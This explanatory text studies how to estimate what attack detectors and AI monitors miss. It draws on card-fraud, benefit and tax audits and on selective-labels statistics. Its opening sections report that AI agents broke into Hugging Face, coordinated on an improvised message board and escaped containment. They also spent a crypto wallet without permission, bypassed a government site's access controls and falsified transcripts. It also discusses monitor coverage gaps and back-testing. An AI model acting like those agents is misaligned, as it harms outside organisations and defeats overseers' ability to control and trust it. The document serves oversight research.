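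Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running on those tests. This was a failure of coverage, so it can't be used to estimate the monitors' recall on the traffic they did read.

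People and other security tools noticed signs of trouble several times. The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What drew attention | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised in an internal software store, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of the incident response in early July were still unaware of the board's existence |
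| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | The software store had crashed after heavy use by agents | Responders found unauthorized administrator access and rebuilt the store, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly announced an intrusion | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
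| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated, at first without seeing any link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored on an outside service | Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which helped connect the two cases |

Hugging Face, the victim, announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection four days later, prompted by an alert about different activity on its own systems rather than by the announcement. Without that alert, the connection would have depended on Hugging Face tracing the attack back to OpenAI. It might have managed this, because it had found an OpenAI hostname while investigating.

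The security tool flagged real misbehavior on June 27, and a person then looked at it. The system as a whole still failed, because the agents continued.

### What the later searches found

After the intrusion, OpenAI ran a retrospective log search, applying new methods to old records of the reasoning, actions and outputs in millions of past runs. CTech, citing Reuters, reported around the start of August that the review had already found more cases of agents escaping their intended containment. One of Reuters' sources said that the cases were limited and that none of the agents was believed to have left OpenAI's own network. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

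In one case, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found and made public that OpenAI agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. That history is a useful independent source because they could do this without OpenAI's logs.

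When outsiders make an incident public, that doesn't prove the operator missed it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the wiki case only after Reuters had covered it, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. To count it as a miss, we would need to know whether a monitor was running and when staff first found out, and we can't determine either from the publication date.

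Later that month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would disclose such behavior and included six reports from the previous six months. By mid-October, the disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. On June 26, in one of the four, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use, and OpenAI discovered this in September.

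In another of the June incidents, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. Forlini writes that an automated grader assessed the agent's work but didn't consistently flag the behavior as a problem.

The concentration of incidents in May and June is hard to interpret. Agents may have misbehaved more then, or OpenAI may have searched those months more thoroughly because they led up to the intrusion. Some later incidents may also not have been found yet. If incidents take two or three months to find, a list published in October would contain few from August and September.

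The insurers' correction can't show how much of the decline after June is real, because OpenAI changed how it looks for incidents. It now monitors all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, and the newest case on the list, from October 6, was public within ten days. Summer delays therefore don't predict autumn delays. OpenAI also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, so part of the decline is probably real.

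The notices to more than 100 organizations could also help estimate the reporting probability, r. OpenAI could ask each organization whether it had noticed the activity and complained before the notice arrived. If three out of 100 had, the estimate of r would be 3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%. That estimate would apply to incidents that a log search can find, and organizations may be even less likely to notice the others.

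Like the original detector, a retrospective search misses some attacks, so adding the attacks it finds to those already known gives only an upper limit on the detector's recall. Searches built around a known incident are best at finding similar incidents.

Even an intensive search of one incident can leave gaps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion. The investigators returned to OpenAI twice after their first visit, partly because their earlier data was incomplete. They still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading.

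The records may not be entirely accurate either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI also observed tampering with records of tool use, but reports that none of it affected the logs its graders and monitors read. A search should use the logs that are hardest for an agent to alter and compare them with records kept outside the agent's reach, as the wiki researchers could.

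### Would the current monitor have caught it?

Back-testing means running a detector on past incidents to see whether it would have caught them. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems" if it had been running.

This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and the monitor reads their reasoning. They set up a new message board on the afternoon of July 8, and the first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging Face server came about 60 hours later. A monitor that took a day and a half to react would still have given a day's warning.

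But OpenAI had also used its investigation of the incident to improve the monitor's recall on the same types of behavior. OpenAI doesn't say outright whether the current monitor includes those improvements. If it does, it would probably pass the back-test even if it had not become better at catching anything else.

Even without hindsight, this would be a single success, and one catch in one attempt gives a 95% lower bound on recall of 5%. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, but they shared methods and influenced one another, so they aren't 1,200 independent tests.

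The number of agents also made the incident easier to catch. More than 50 had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. If a monitor had a 5% chance of flagging each agent, independently of the others, it would still flag at least one of 50 about 92% of the time. A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 agents acting alone could therefore have passed this back-test.

Paging the security team also doesn't by itself stop the agents. On June 27, an alert reached the right people and they let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Whether they do will depend partly on how many false alarms they get, which a back-test on one incident can't measure.

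The back-test is reasonable evidence that OpenAI should have been running monitors on these tests, but weak evidence about how many future incidents the monitors will miss. Testing a version of the monitor saved before the intrusion would be fairer, because nobody could have adjusted it to fit that intrusion.

OpenAI could also improve the monitor using 18 of the 19 incidents on its list, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each incident. Incidents from the same training run should be left out together, since they may be nearly identical. OpenAI would also need to run the monitor on ordinary traffic at the same alert threshold and count the false alarms.

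If the 19 incidents were independent and the monitor caught every one, recall on similar incidents would be at least 85% with 95% confidence. Any incidents that OpenAI found with the monitor would have to be excluded, because the monitor is already known to catch them. The remaining incidents would still be ones that somebody discovered, and the monitor might do much worse on incidents that nobody has found.

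## How fraud detection measures what it missed

Banks and government agencies have estimated undetected fraud for decades, and their methods depend on whether anyone complains. When a thief uses a stolen card, the cardholder usually notices the charge and disputes it, and the business that made the sale loses the money in what the industry calls a chargeback. Nobody disputes a tax return that leaves out income or a benefit claim that hides a job, so agencies have to search for those cases themselves.

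A card company learns about missed frauds when disputes come in a few weeks later. But its fraud model usually blocks the payments it flags, and nobody learns whether a blocked payment was fraud because it never goes through. The operator in the running example has the opposite problem. Its reviewers read every flagged request, so it knows about its catches and false alarms but not its misses.

| | Flagged cases | Unflagged cases |
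|---|---|---|
| Attack detector in the running example | Reviewers label all of them | No labels |
| Card fraud model that blocks payments | No outcome | Cardholders dispute many of the frauds |
| Tax and benefit checks | Investigators label them | No labels without a random audit |

### Letting some blocked payments through

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, Manapat explained how the payment company Stripe deals with the missing outcomes. Stripe's model gives each payment a risk score, and in the talk's example Stripe blocks payments that score above 50. In the simplest version of the method, Stripe lets a random 5% of those payments through and waits to see whether they are fraudulent.

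The talk illustrates this with made-up numbers for a million payments:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Allowed through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Legitimate, of those allowed | 890,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent, of those allowed | 10,000 | 4,000 |

Each released payment had a 1 in 20 chance of release, so it stands for 20 payments that the model would have blocked. The 4,000 released frauds therefore imply 4,000 × 20 = 80,000 frauds above the threshold, and

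recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000) = 0.89.

Precision is 4,000 / 5,000, or 0.8. Without the release, the company would know about the 10,000 misses but not how many of the 100,000 blocked payments were fraud. Recall could then be anywhere from 0, if none were, to 0.91, if all were.

The estimate is precise, with a 95% interval of about 0.888 to 0.890, because fraud is common among the blocked payments. Releasing 0.5% of the blocked payments would let through only about 400 frauds, and the interval would widen only to 0.884 to 0.893.

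The released frauds cost money and leave customers less protected. The model detects 89% of the 90,000 fraud cases, but the company stops only 76,000 of them, or 84%. However, releasing transactions also lets 1,000 honest customers complete purchases that the model would have blocked.

The cost of releasing payments that the detector would decline depends heavily on its precision. Stripe's *Radar*, a guide for companies that issue cards, suggests aiming for a precision of about 10%, so that at least one in ten declined payments is fraudulent. At that precision, about nine in ten released payments would be legitimate, so the company would lose much less by releasing them than it would at a higher precision.

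### Releasing more of the doubtful payments

Releasing a uniform 5% of blocked payments uses much of the budget on payments that are almost certainly fraud. Manapat recommends releasing more of the payments just above the threshold and very few of those with the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. If the company decides it can afford to lose $10,000 a month this way, it would learn more by spending most of that on payments the model is unsure about.

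The weights then vary. Each allowed payment counts as one over its chance of being allowed, as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator for targeted audits. The talk's example has six payments:

| Score | Chance of being allowed | Action | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Allowed | Legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | Allowed | Fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 0.30 | Blocked | Unknown | None |
| 60 | 0.25 | Released | Legitimate | 4 |
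| 65 | 0.20 | Released | Fraud | 5 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | Blocked | Unknown | None |

The allowed payments that scored above 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 5 / 9, or 0.56. All the fraud has a total weight of 6, so recall is 5 / 6, or 0.83. Six payments are far too few for a real estimate, but the calculation is the same for millions.

The company can also use the same records to see how a different threshold would have performed. Blocking only payments that score above 62 would still catch the fraud that scored 65 but would no longer stop the legitimate payment that scored 60. Precision would rise to 1, and recall would stay at 0.83. Blocking payments that score above 40 would catch both frauds, but precision would be only 0.60. The company can also test a new model on these records before using it to block payments.

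This works only if the company records each payment's chance of release when it makes the decision. Stripe's system also logs the score, what the model would have done and what the company did.

Very small chances of release can make the estimate unstable. When Stripe first plotted recall over a rolling 90-day window, the line jumped around. Manapat traced the jumps to single payments with very large weights entering or leaving the window. Suppose a company estimates 10,000 caught frauds and 10,000 missed ones, for a recall of 0.50. If it releases one more payment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of release, and that payment is fraud, the estimate of caught frauds doubles and recall jumps to 0.67.

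A thief whose payment fails will often try the same card again, so the attempts aren't independent, and the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. Retrying also makes it more likely that a payment gets through. If each payment has a 5% chance of being released, a thief who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Manapat's solution is to make one random decision for each checkout session and apply it to every attempt in the session. The operator of an attack detector would have to make one decision per campaign, since releasing random requests from a campaign would show little about what the whole campaign could have done.

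### Errors in the dispute labels

The calculation treats disputed payments as fraud and undisputed ones as legitimate. Either assumption can be wrong, and disputes also take time to arrive.

Stripe tells card issuers that disputes can take several weeks, and recommends that they leave out the last 60 days of data and use, for example, the 90 days before that. For the same reason, a model in Manapat's talk that goes live on December 31 has been trained on payments only up to September and tested on October's, so the company's estimate of its recall is always about two months old.

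Delay doesn't necessarily bias the result. If cardholders dispute released and missed frauds equally quickly, both counts are too low by the same proportion, and recall stays the same. But a company will overestimate recall if it counts every blocked payment as a catch immediately but waits for disputes to count the misses. If only 2,000 of the 10,000 missed frauds have led to disputes so far, a company that blocked 100,000 payments would calculate a recall of 0.98.

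Some frauds never lead to a successful dispute. The cardholder may not notice a small charge. Card networks also disallow some disputes, depending on details such as whether the buyer passed an extra identity check or used the card's chip. Stripe labels payments by how likely a fraud dispute is to succeed, and the network almost always automatically rejects disputes over payments in the lowest group. A company that counts only successful disputes will treat these frauds as legitimate payments.

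Cardholders also dispute honest purchases. They may not recognize the business's name on a statement, may not know that a family member used the card, or may want the money back. The table shows how these errors would affect the estimate in the talk's example, where the true recall is 0.89.

| What cardholders do | Estimated caught frauds | Estimated missed frauds | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
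| Dispute every fraud and nothing else | 80,000 | 10,000 | 0.89 |
| Dispute half of all frauds | 40,000 | 5,000 | 0.89 |
| Dispute 90% of released frauds but half of missed ones | 72,000 | 5,000 | 0.94 |
| Dispute every fraud and 1% of honest purchases | 80,200 | 18,900 | 0.81 |

In the second row, the company doesn't need to know how often cardholders dispute fraud, because the reporting probability is the same for both groups and cancels out. But estimated precision falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

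The third row is probably more realistic. The model and the cardholder are both likely to miss a small charge that looks like the cardholder's usual spending. These shared misses make recall look too high, just as they bias capture-recapture estimates.

In the last row, mistaken disputes make recall look too low. Only 1% of honest purchases are disputed, but 890,000 honest purchases fall below the threshold, so 8,900 of them are wrongly counted as missed fraud. Fraud is much rarer in real card payments than in this example, so the same rate of mistaken disputes would lower the recall estimate even more.

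### Random audits of benefit claims

When no victim complains, agencies use random audits. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits to about 24 million people, has done this since 1995. According to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), its latest figures are based on 13,043 randomly selected claims, about 0.05% of those being paid. A specialist team compares official records, interviews the claimant and asks for evidence. For benefits that depend on income and savings, the evidence includes statements for all of the claimant's bank accounts.

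DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that the department overpaid £9.9 billion in the financial year ending in 2026, or 3.2% of its benefit spending. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) attributes £6.8 billion of this to fraud, £2.0 billion to claimants' mistakes and £1.1 billion to officials' mistakes.

Such a small sample is enough because wrong payments are common. DWP overpaid 21 in every 100 claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. A sample of 3,998 claims would contain about 840 overpaid ones.

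These audits also depend on what DWP counts as fraud. Reviewers need only suspect dishonest intent, a much lower standard than a court would apply. If a claimant doesn't respond to the review, DWP stops the payments and counts the claim as fraud. Until recently, the claim stayed in the fraud figures even if the person later claimed again successfully. DWP now checks the missing evidence when people claim again, and this change alone removed £130 million from the previous year's estimate for Universal Credit.

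The definition matters even more for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. DWP's headline figure for overpayments is 2.3% of spending. This excludes another 3.6% paid to people whose needs had changed but whom the department wouldn't have expected to know they should report it. Including these payments would more than double the figure, a larger change than most improvements in sampling could produce.

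Reviewers are unlikely to see cash earnings that a claimant never puts in a bank. DWP expects the effect to be small, but it can't confirm that from its reviews. DWP also excludes advances on Universal Credit, where it estimates fraud and error at between £20 million and £90 million.

The sample isn't perfectly random either, because the team dropped 2,315 of the selected claims and replaced most of them. The most common reason was that the department had recently checked the claim or was about to. If recent checks make claims more accurate, leaving these claims out would raise the estimate.

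Like the prevalence figures that social media platforms publish, these audits measure what gets through, not recall. They sample only claims in payment, so they leave out fraud that officials stopped at the application stage. To estimate recall, DWP would need to add those cases to the total. The roughly £1.2 billion it recovered in the year doesn't measure how much it detected that year, because some of that money may relate to overpayments from earlier years, and officials may have detected other overpayments without getting the money back.

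### Random audits of tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of individual tax returns through its National Research Program. It uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the taxes people owe and the taxes they pay voluntarily and on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that this gap averaged $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, about 15% of the tax owed.

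The IRS's latest tax gap projection is $696 billion for 2022. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, says it still relies on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, adjusted for later filing patterns. The IRS had planned an update for the fall of 2025 but delayed it. The 2022 projection was still the latest in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). The $606 billion in that title excludes about $90 billion that the IRS expects to collect eventually.

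Dividing $90 billion by $696 billion gives 13%, but this isn't the IRS's recall, because both figures include tax that nobody has to detect. Some of the $90 billion comes from people who pay late, and the IRS counts $94 billion of the gap as tax that people reported on time but didn't pay on time. A better estimate of recall would be the share of incorrect returns in the random sample that the ordinary selection system would also have chosen for audit.

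The tax gap includes honest mistakes as well as fraud, and the IRS doesn't have enough data to separate the two. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimated the fraud alone at between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, using simulations that combined data on known and suspected cases, the tax gap and hidden economic activity. The upper figure is 2.6 times the lower one, even though the estimate draws on years of random audits.

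### Estimating what the auditors missed

An audit finds only what the examiner can recognize. Comparing the examiner's findings with independent records is one way to measure the rest. In an early study, the IRS checked audit results against reports that employers, banks and others had filed about taxpayers' income. Of the income that appeared in these reports but not on tax returns, examiners had missed $2.28 for every dollar they found. The IRS then multiplied the unreported income that examiners had found without such reports by 3.28 to estimate the total.

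That calculation takes a miss rate measured on income that third parties had reported to the IRS and applies it to income that no third party had reported. According to GAO, taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when third parties report most of it, but about 55% when third parties report little or none.

Detection-controlled estimation uses differences between examiners instead. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied it to random audits of US tax returns for 1982 and 1985. The model has two equations. The first describes how much income a taxpayer hides:

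evasion = β₁ × taxpayer's characteristics + random error, or zero if this is negative.

The second describes how much of it the examiner finds:

share detected = β₂ × examiner's and return's characteristics + random error, limited to between 0 and 1.

The audit records show only the amount of evasion multiplied by the share detected. The taxpayer's characteristics include income, tax rate and whether the person owns a business. The examiner's characteristics include pay grade and, for examiners with at least 15 cases in the sample, a separate term for each one's average success.

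If an examiner finds nothing, either the taxpayer hid nothing or the examiner missed it. The chance of a clean audit is therefore

P(no evasion) + P(evasion) × P(not detected).

If the examiner finds $1,000, that is either the full amount or part of a larger one. The model calculates the probability of each audit result by allowing for both possibilities. The estimates for the coefficients, β₁ and β₂, and for the spread of the random errors are the values that make the actual results most likely.

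Suppose two examiners audit similar groups of taxpayers. One finds an average of $1,000 of evasion per return and the other finds $500. The second examiner probably detects half as much of the evasion as the first, but this doesn't show how much the first one misses. The examiners could be detecting 100% and 50% of an average evasion of $1,000, or 50% and 25% of an average of $2,000. Distinguishing these cases requires further assumptions in the model, such as the shape of the random errors' distribution.

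Feinstein estimated that examiners detected about half of the evasion on average, but urged caution about this figure for much the same reason. The multiplier for 1985 was 1.96, with a 90% interval of plus or minus 0.49. Each dollar of evasion that examiners found therefore implied $1.96 in total, and their recall was between about 0.41 and 0.68.

The IRS now adjusts its audit results to match what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found. This has a very large effect:

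| Underreporting by individuals, average for 2014 to 2016 | Found by audits | After adjustment | Share found by audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All income and credits | $145 billion | $278 billion | 52% |
| Sole proprietors' income | $34 billion | $80 billion | 43% |

Nearly half of the estimate for individuals comes from this adjustment. If every examiner, including the best one, misses some kind of evasion, the estimate is too low. GAO describes a pilot in which specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and regular examiners reviewed the same returns, all with incomes above $30 million. The specialists generally identified different potential problems than the regular examiners did. If regular examiners usually miss those problems, the adjustment leaves them out.

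The estimate can also be too high, because Feinstein's model assumes that examiners never report evasion that isn't there. An overzealous examiner who disallows legitimate deductions could look like the best one, and the adjustment would then raise the other examiners' results toward that examiner's inflated figures.

IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether the method's estimates are too high or too low. They find the method hard to test because they can't audit the same taxpayer twice.

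An operator with several human reviewers could use the same idea and test it. In the running example, an AI judge reads all the unflagged requests and reports 10,159 of them, of which 160 are real attacks. Suppose two reviewers each read a random half of the reported requests. One recognizes 90% of the attacks and confirms 72, and the other recognizes 60% and confirms 48, for a total of 120. Raising the second reviewer's result to match the first gives 144, which still leaves out the 10% of attacks that the better reviewer misses.

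If both reviewers read all 10,159 requests, they would confirm 144 and 96 attacks, with about 86 in common. The capture-recapture formula then gives 144 × 96 / 86, or about 161 attacks in total. This doubles the work and assumes the two reviewers don't tend to miss the same attacks, but it doesn't require either to be perfect.

Comparing reviewers on the random audit itself wouldn't work, because the audit would usually contain no missed attacks. The IRS may face a milder version of this problem. Its method generally requires each examiner to audit at least 15 returns with the same type of income, and the sample is much smaller than it used to be.

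### What carries over to attack detection

Releasing blocked cases measures false alarms, but it gives recall only if the missed cases also get labels. Suppose the detector in the running example blocks the 1,000 requests it flags and the operator releases a random 5% of them. About 40 of the 50 released requests would be attacks, which implies 800 attacks among the 1,000 and a precision of 0.8. The operator could have learned this by having people review the flagged requests. The operator still wouldn't know the recall, because the released requests would look the same whether the detector had missed 200 attacks or 3,000.

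Victims' reports could in principle supply the missing labels, as they do for card payments. If victims report 3% of successful attacks, the operator would expect about six reports from the 200 missed attacks and 1.2 from the 40 released ones. Multiplying the 1.2 by 20 gives 24, and 24 / (24 + 6) gives the correct recall of 0.8. But there is a 30% chance that victims would report none of the released attacks, and the estimate would then be zero.

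The operator would also have deliberately let 40 attacks through. A card company can put a price on a released fraud and repay the victim, but nobody can do that for instructions for making a weapon, and an operator shouldn't release such a request to improve a statistic. Waiting for a victim to report the harm is no better when the harm might be severe or when, as with most requests for harmful text, no victim would ever see the request. The operator can instead test a blocked request on an isolated copy of the system to learn whether it would have worked, as with candidate seeds.

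Random selection does carry over, because reading a request doesn't put anyone at risk. As in a targeted audit, the operator can favor suspicious requests as long as every request has a known chance of selection. The IRS is moving in this direction. Its newer design uses AI models to sort returns into groups, then draws one sample of about 1,500 in which every return has a chance of selection. A second sample of about 2,500 concentrates on returns where an audit would probably change the tax substantially. The IRS couldn't estimate the total from the second sample alone, because it leaves out returns that look safe.

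Agencies also budget for measurement separately from catching fraud. DWP's reviewers could probably find more fraud per hour by investigating suspicious claims, but the department could then no longer estimate the total. Measurement budgets are easy to cut. According to the GAO report, the National Research Program's sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 14,000 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. The IRS attributed the reduction since 2016 to declining resources. An AI developer under pressure to investigate alerts could easily cut measurement too, and it could not then estimate how many attacks it missed from its alert records alone.

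## Training a detector only on the cases it flagged

A developer that reviews only its alerts has little else to train the next version of its detector on. The retraining loop usually works like this:

1. The detector flags some requests and passes the rest.
2. Reviewers label each flagged request as an attack or a false alarm.
3. The operator either leaves the unflagged requests out of the training data or labels them all harmless.
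4. The next version learns from these labels, replaces the old one and determines which requests the reviewers see next.

*SafeGPT* (2026), a proposed filter for companies whose staff use language models, has a loop of this general kind. It retrains periodically on user feedback, using false alarms to adjust its thresholds and missed violations to extend its coverage. But a missed violation is used in retraining only if somebody reports it, and an employee who deliberately got something past the filter won't report it. The design also prioritizes feedback on cases the model is unsure about, so violations it confidently classed as safe come last.

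### Labeling the unflagged requests harmless

In the running example, this choice adds 9,999,000 cases labeled harmless, of which only 200 (0.002%) are attacks. But 162 of those mislabeled attacks are novel, and the training data contain only 88 novel attacks labeled correctly.

Suppose the new model can distinguish novel attacks from ordinary requests, but can't distinguish the novel attacks the old detector caught from the ones it missed. It gives every novel attack the same score, 88 / 250, or about 0.35. If it flags only requests that score above 0.5, it misses every novel attack. Assuming it still catches 712 of the familiar attacks, true recall falls from 0.80 to 0.71.

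The operator's own figures don't show this. Reviewers confirm 712 attacks among the new flags, and 712 / 712 is still 100%. Confirmed attacks have dropped by 11%, but that could just as easily mean there were fewer attacks.

Testing doesn't help if the tests use the same labels. Scored against those labels, a version that lets all 250 novel attacks through makes 88 mistakes and a version that flags them all makes 162, so the operator would choose the first. Running the new version on last month's 800 confirmed attacks would at least show that it no longer catches 88 of them.

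The problem gets worse each month because reviewers no longer see any novel attacks, so another 250 are added to the data with a harmless label. If the operator adds the new data to the old, the score for novel attacks falls to 88 / 500, or 0.18, after the second month and to 0.12 after the third.

A lower threshold could reverse the outcome. At 0.3, the new version would flag all 250 novel attacks, the reviewers would label them correctly, and recall would rise to 0.96. The same loop can improve detection of one kind of attack and eliminate detection of another, depending on whether each kind's score starts above or below the threshold. Harmless requests that resemble the attacks make it more likely that detection is eliminated. If there were 250 of them, all unflagged, the group's score would start at 0.18, even though half its requests would be attacks.

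### Leaving the unflagged requests out

Leaving out the unflagged requests adds no false labels. The training data consist of 800 attacks and 200 false alarms, and all 88 novel attacks in the data are labeled correctly. A model that recognizes the novel method would flag all 250 novel attacks.

A detector trained only on flagged requests is trained on no ordinary requests. Attacks make up 80% of its training data but 0.01% of the traffic. If it wrongly flags even 0.1% of ordinary requests, reviewers will get about 10,000 false alarms a month. It also can't learn from any feature that all the flagged requests share. If the old detector flagged only requests that mention passwords, every training example mentions them, so the new detector can't learn from the data that mentioning passwords matters.

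The operator could avoid the false alarms by running the new model only on requests that the old detector has flagged. The new model can then remove flags but never add any. If it wrongly clears 5% of the flagged attacks, recall drops from 0.80 to 0.76.

| What the operator does | Training labels for novel attacks | Recall of the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Labels unflagged requests harmless | 88 attack, 162 harmless | 0.71 |
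| Leaves them out and runs the new model on all traffic | 88 attack | 0.96, with many false alarms |
| Leaves them out and runs the new model only on old flags | 88 attack | At most 0.80 |

If the old detector never flags some kind of attack, the training data contain either no examples of it or only examples labeled harmless.

### The selective labels problem

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described the general problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them, so past decisions determine which outcomes are available for training or testing a model. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the problem is closely related to verification bias in medicine.

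De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, express the problem as a difference between two probabilities. Let Y = 1 mean that a request is an attack, X stand for everything the model can see about the request, and D = 1 mean that the detector flagged it. The operator wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), but training on reviewed flags estimates

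P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1),

which is the chance that a request like this is an attack given that the detector flagged it.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, show how the old decision rule shapes the new training data. Leaving out their terms for fairness, the share of each kind of case in the data is proportional to

P(Y | X) × P(D = 1 | X) × P(X).

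The middle term is the chance of a flag. In the running example, it lowers the share of novel attacks from 25% among all attacks to 11% among those in the training data.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that training on data collected under a fixed threshold can produce a worse rule than the best available. If the old rule never flags a group of requests that would be worth flagging, the collected data contain no requests from that group. Two new rules that differ only in how they treat the group will then score the same on the data, and training may settle on either one. Collecting more data in the same way won't help.

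Correcting for selective labels usually requires two conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs both to produce a single estimate instead of a range:

- Missing at random: among requests that look the same to the model, those with labels are no more or less likely to be attacks than those without.
- Overlap: every kind of request has some chance of getting a label.

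An automated detector with a fixed threshold can satisfy the first condition, because its decision depends only on its inputs, and the new model may have the same inputs. But it violates the second, because no request below the threshold can get a label. Human decisions often satisfy the second condition but violate the first. Judges disagree, so most kinds of defendant have some chance of release, but a judge may have information that the model lacks.

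Lakkaraju and colleagues use those disagreements in a method called contraction. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, removes those the model rates as riskiest, and checks how many of the rest failed to return. This estimates how the model would perform at a stricter judge's release rate. An operator whose threshold varied between customers could try something similar, but it would learn nothing about requests that scored below the lowest threshold.

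### Heckman's correction

Economists met the same difficulty in studies of wages, which they can see only for people who have jobs. James Heckman's 1979 model has one equation for the outcome and another for selection:

outcome = βx + u, seen only if γz + v > 0.

Here x and z are known characteristics, and u and v are random errors. If the errors are related, people with jobs aren't typical of everyone with the same characteristics. Assuming that the errors follow a joint normal distribution, with v scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the average outcome among the selected cases is

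βx + ρσ × φ(γz) / Φ(γz),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors, σ is the standard deviation of u, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The analyst first estimates γ from who was selected, then calculates the last fraction for each case and includes it when estimating β.

The method works best when some variable affects whether a request is flagged but not whether it is an attack. Reviewer staffing might be such a variable if an operator lowered its threshold in weeks when more reviewers were available. Even then, the evidence comes only from requests just below the usual threshold. Estimates of attacks that scored far below it would depend almost entirely on the assumed normal distribution.

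### Treating unflagged requests as unlabeled

Instead of calling the unflagged requests harmless, the operator can call them unlabeled. Learning from positive and unlabeled data is a field of its own, and one of its best-known methods comes from a 2008 paper by Charles Elkan and Keith Noto. They assume that the labeled positives are a random draw from all positives. Let s = 1 mean that a request has an attack label, and let c be the chance that an attack gets one. Then

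P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(Y = 1 | x).

The operator trains a model to predict which requests have an attack label, then divides the model's scores by c. In the running example, reviewers label every attack the detector flags, so c is the detector's recall.

Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the model's scores over labeled positives that it didn't train on. This works if the positives look clearly different from everything else. In the running example, familiar attacks score 712 / 750, or 0.95, and novel ones 0.35. The average over the 800 labeled attacks is

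(712 × 0.95 + 88 × 0.35) / 800 ≈ 0.88,

compared with the true recall of 0.80. The estimate is too high because the labeled attacks aren't a random draw and contain too few novel ones. Dividing the novel attacks' score by 0.88 raises it only to 0.40, so a threshold of 0.5 still passes them all.

*A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes a weaker assumption, under which the chance of a label can depend on the case:

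e(x) = P(s = 1 | x, Y = 1).

Using 0.35 for novel attacks would raise their corrected score to 1, the correct value. But e(x) is the detector's recall on each kind of attack, which the operator doesn't know. Suppose 500 requests look alike and 88 of them have attack labels. All 500 could be attacks, with a recall of 0.18, or only the 88 could be, with a recall of 1. The labels are consistent with both, so the operator needs other information to tell which is true.

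### One-sided feedback

In the apple tasting problem, a worker sorting apples can find out whether one is good only by biting into it. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, 2023) uses the name for any setting where the decision-maker gets feedback only after a positive decision, as in lending and hiring. For a detector, the positive decision is flagging a request.

A flag therefore may catch an attack, and it also gives the operator a label. If a rule considers only the first benefit, it will stop flagging a kind of request that seems harmless, and the operator will never learn whether that was a mistake. *Decision making with limited feedback* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in recidivism prediction and predictive policing, where a model's decisions influence its future training data. According to Kilbertus and colleagues, Ensign and colleagues reduce the problem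 to apple tasting and conclude that the best decisions include some randomness.

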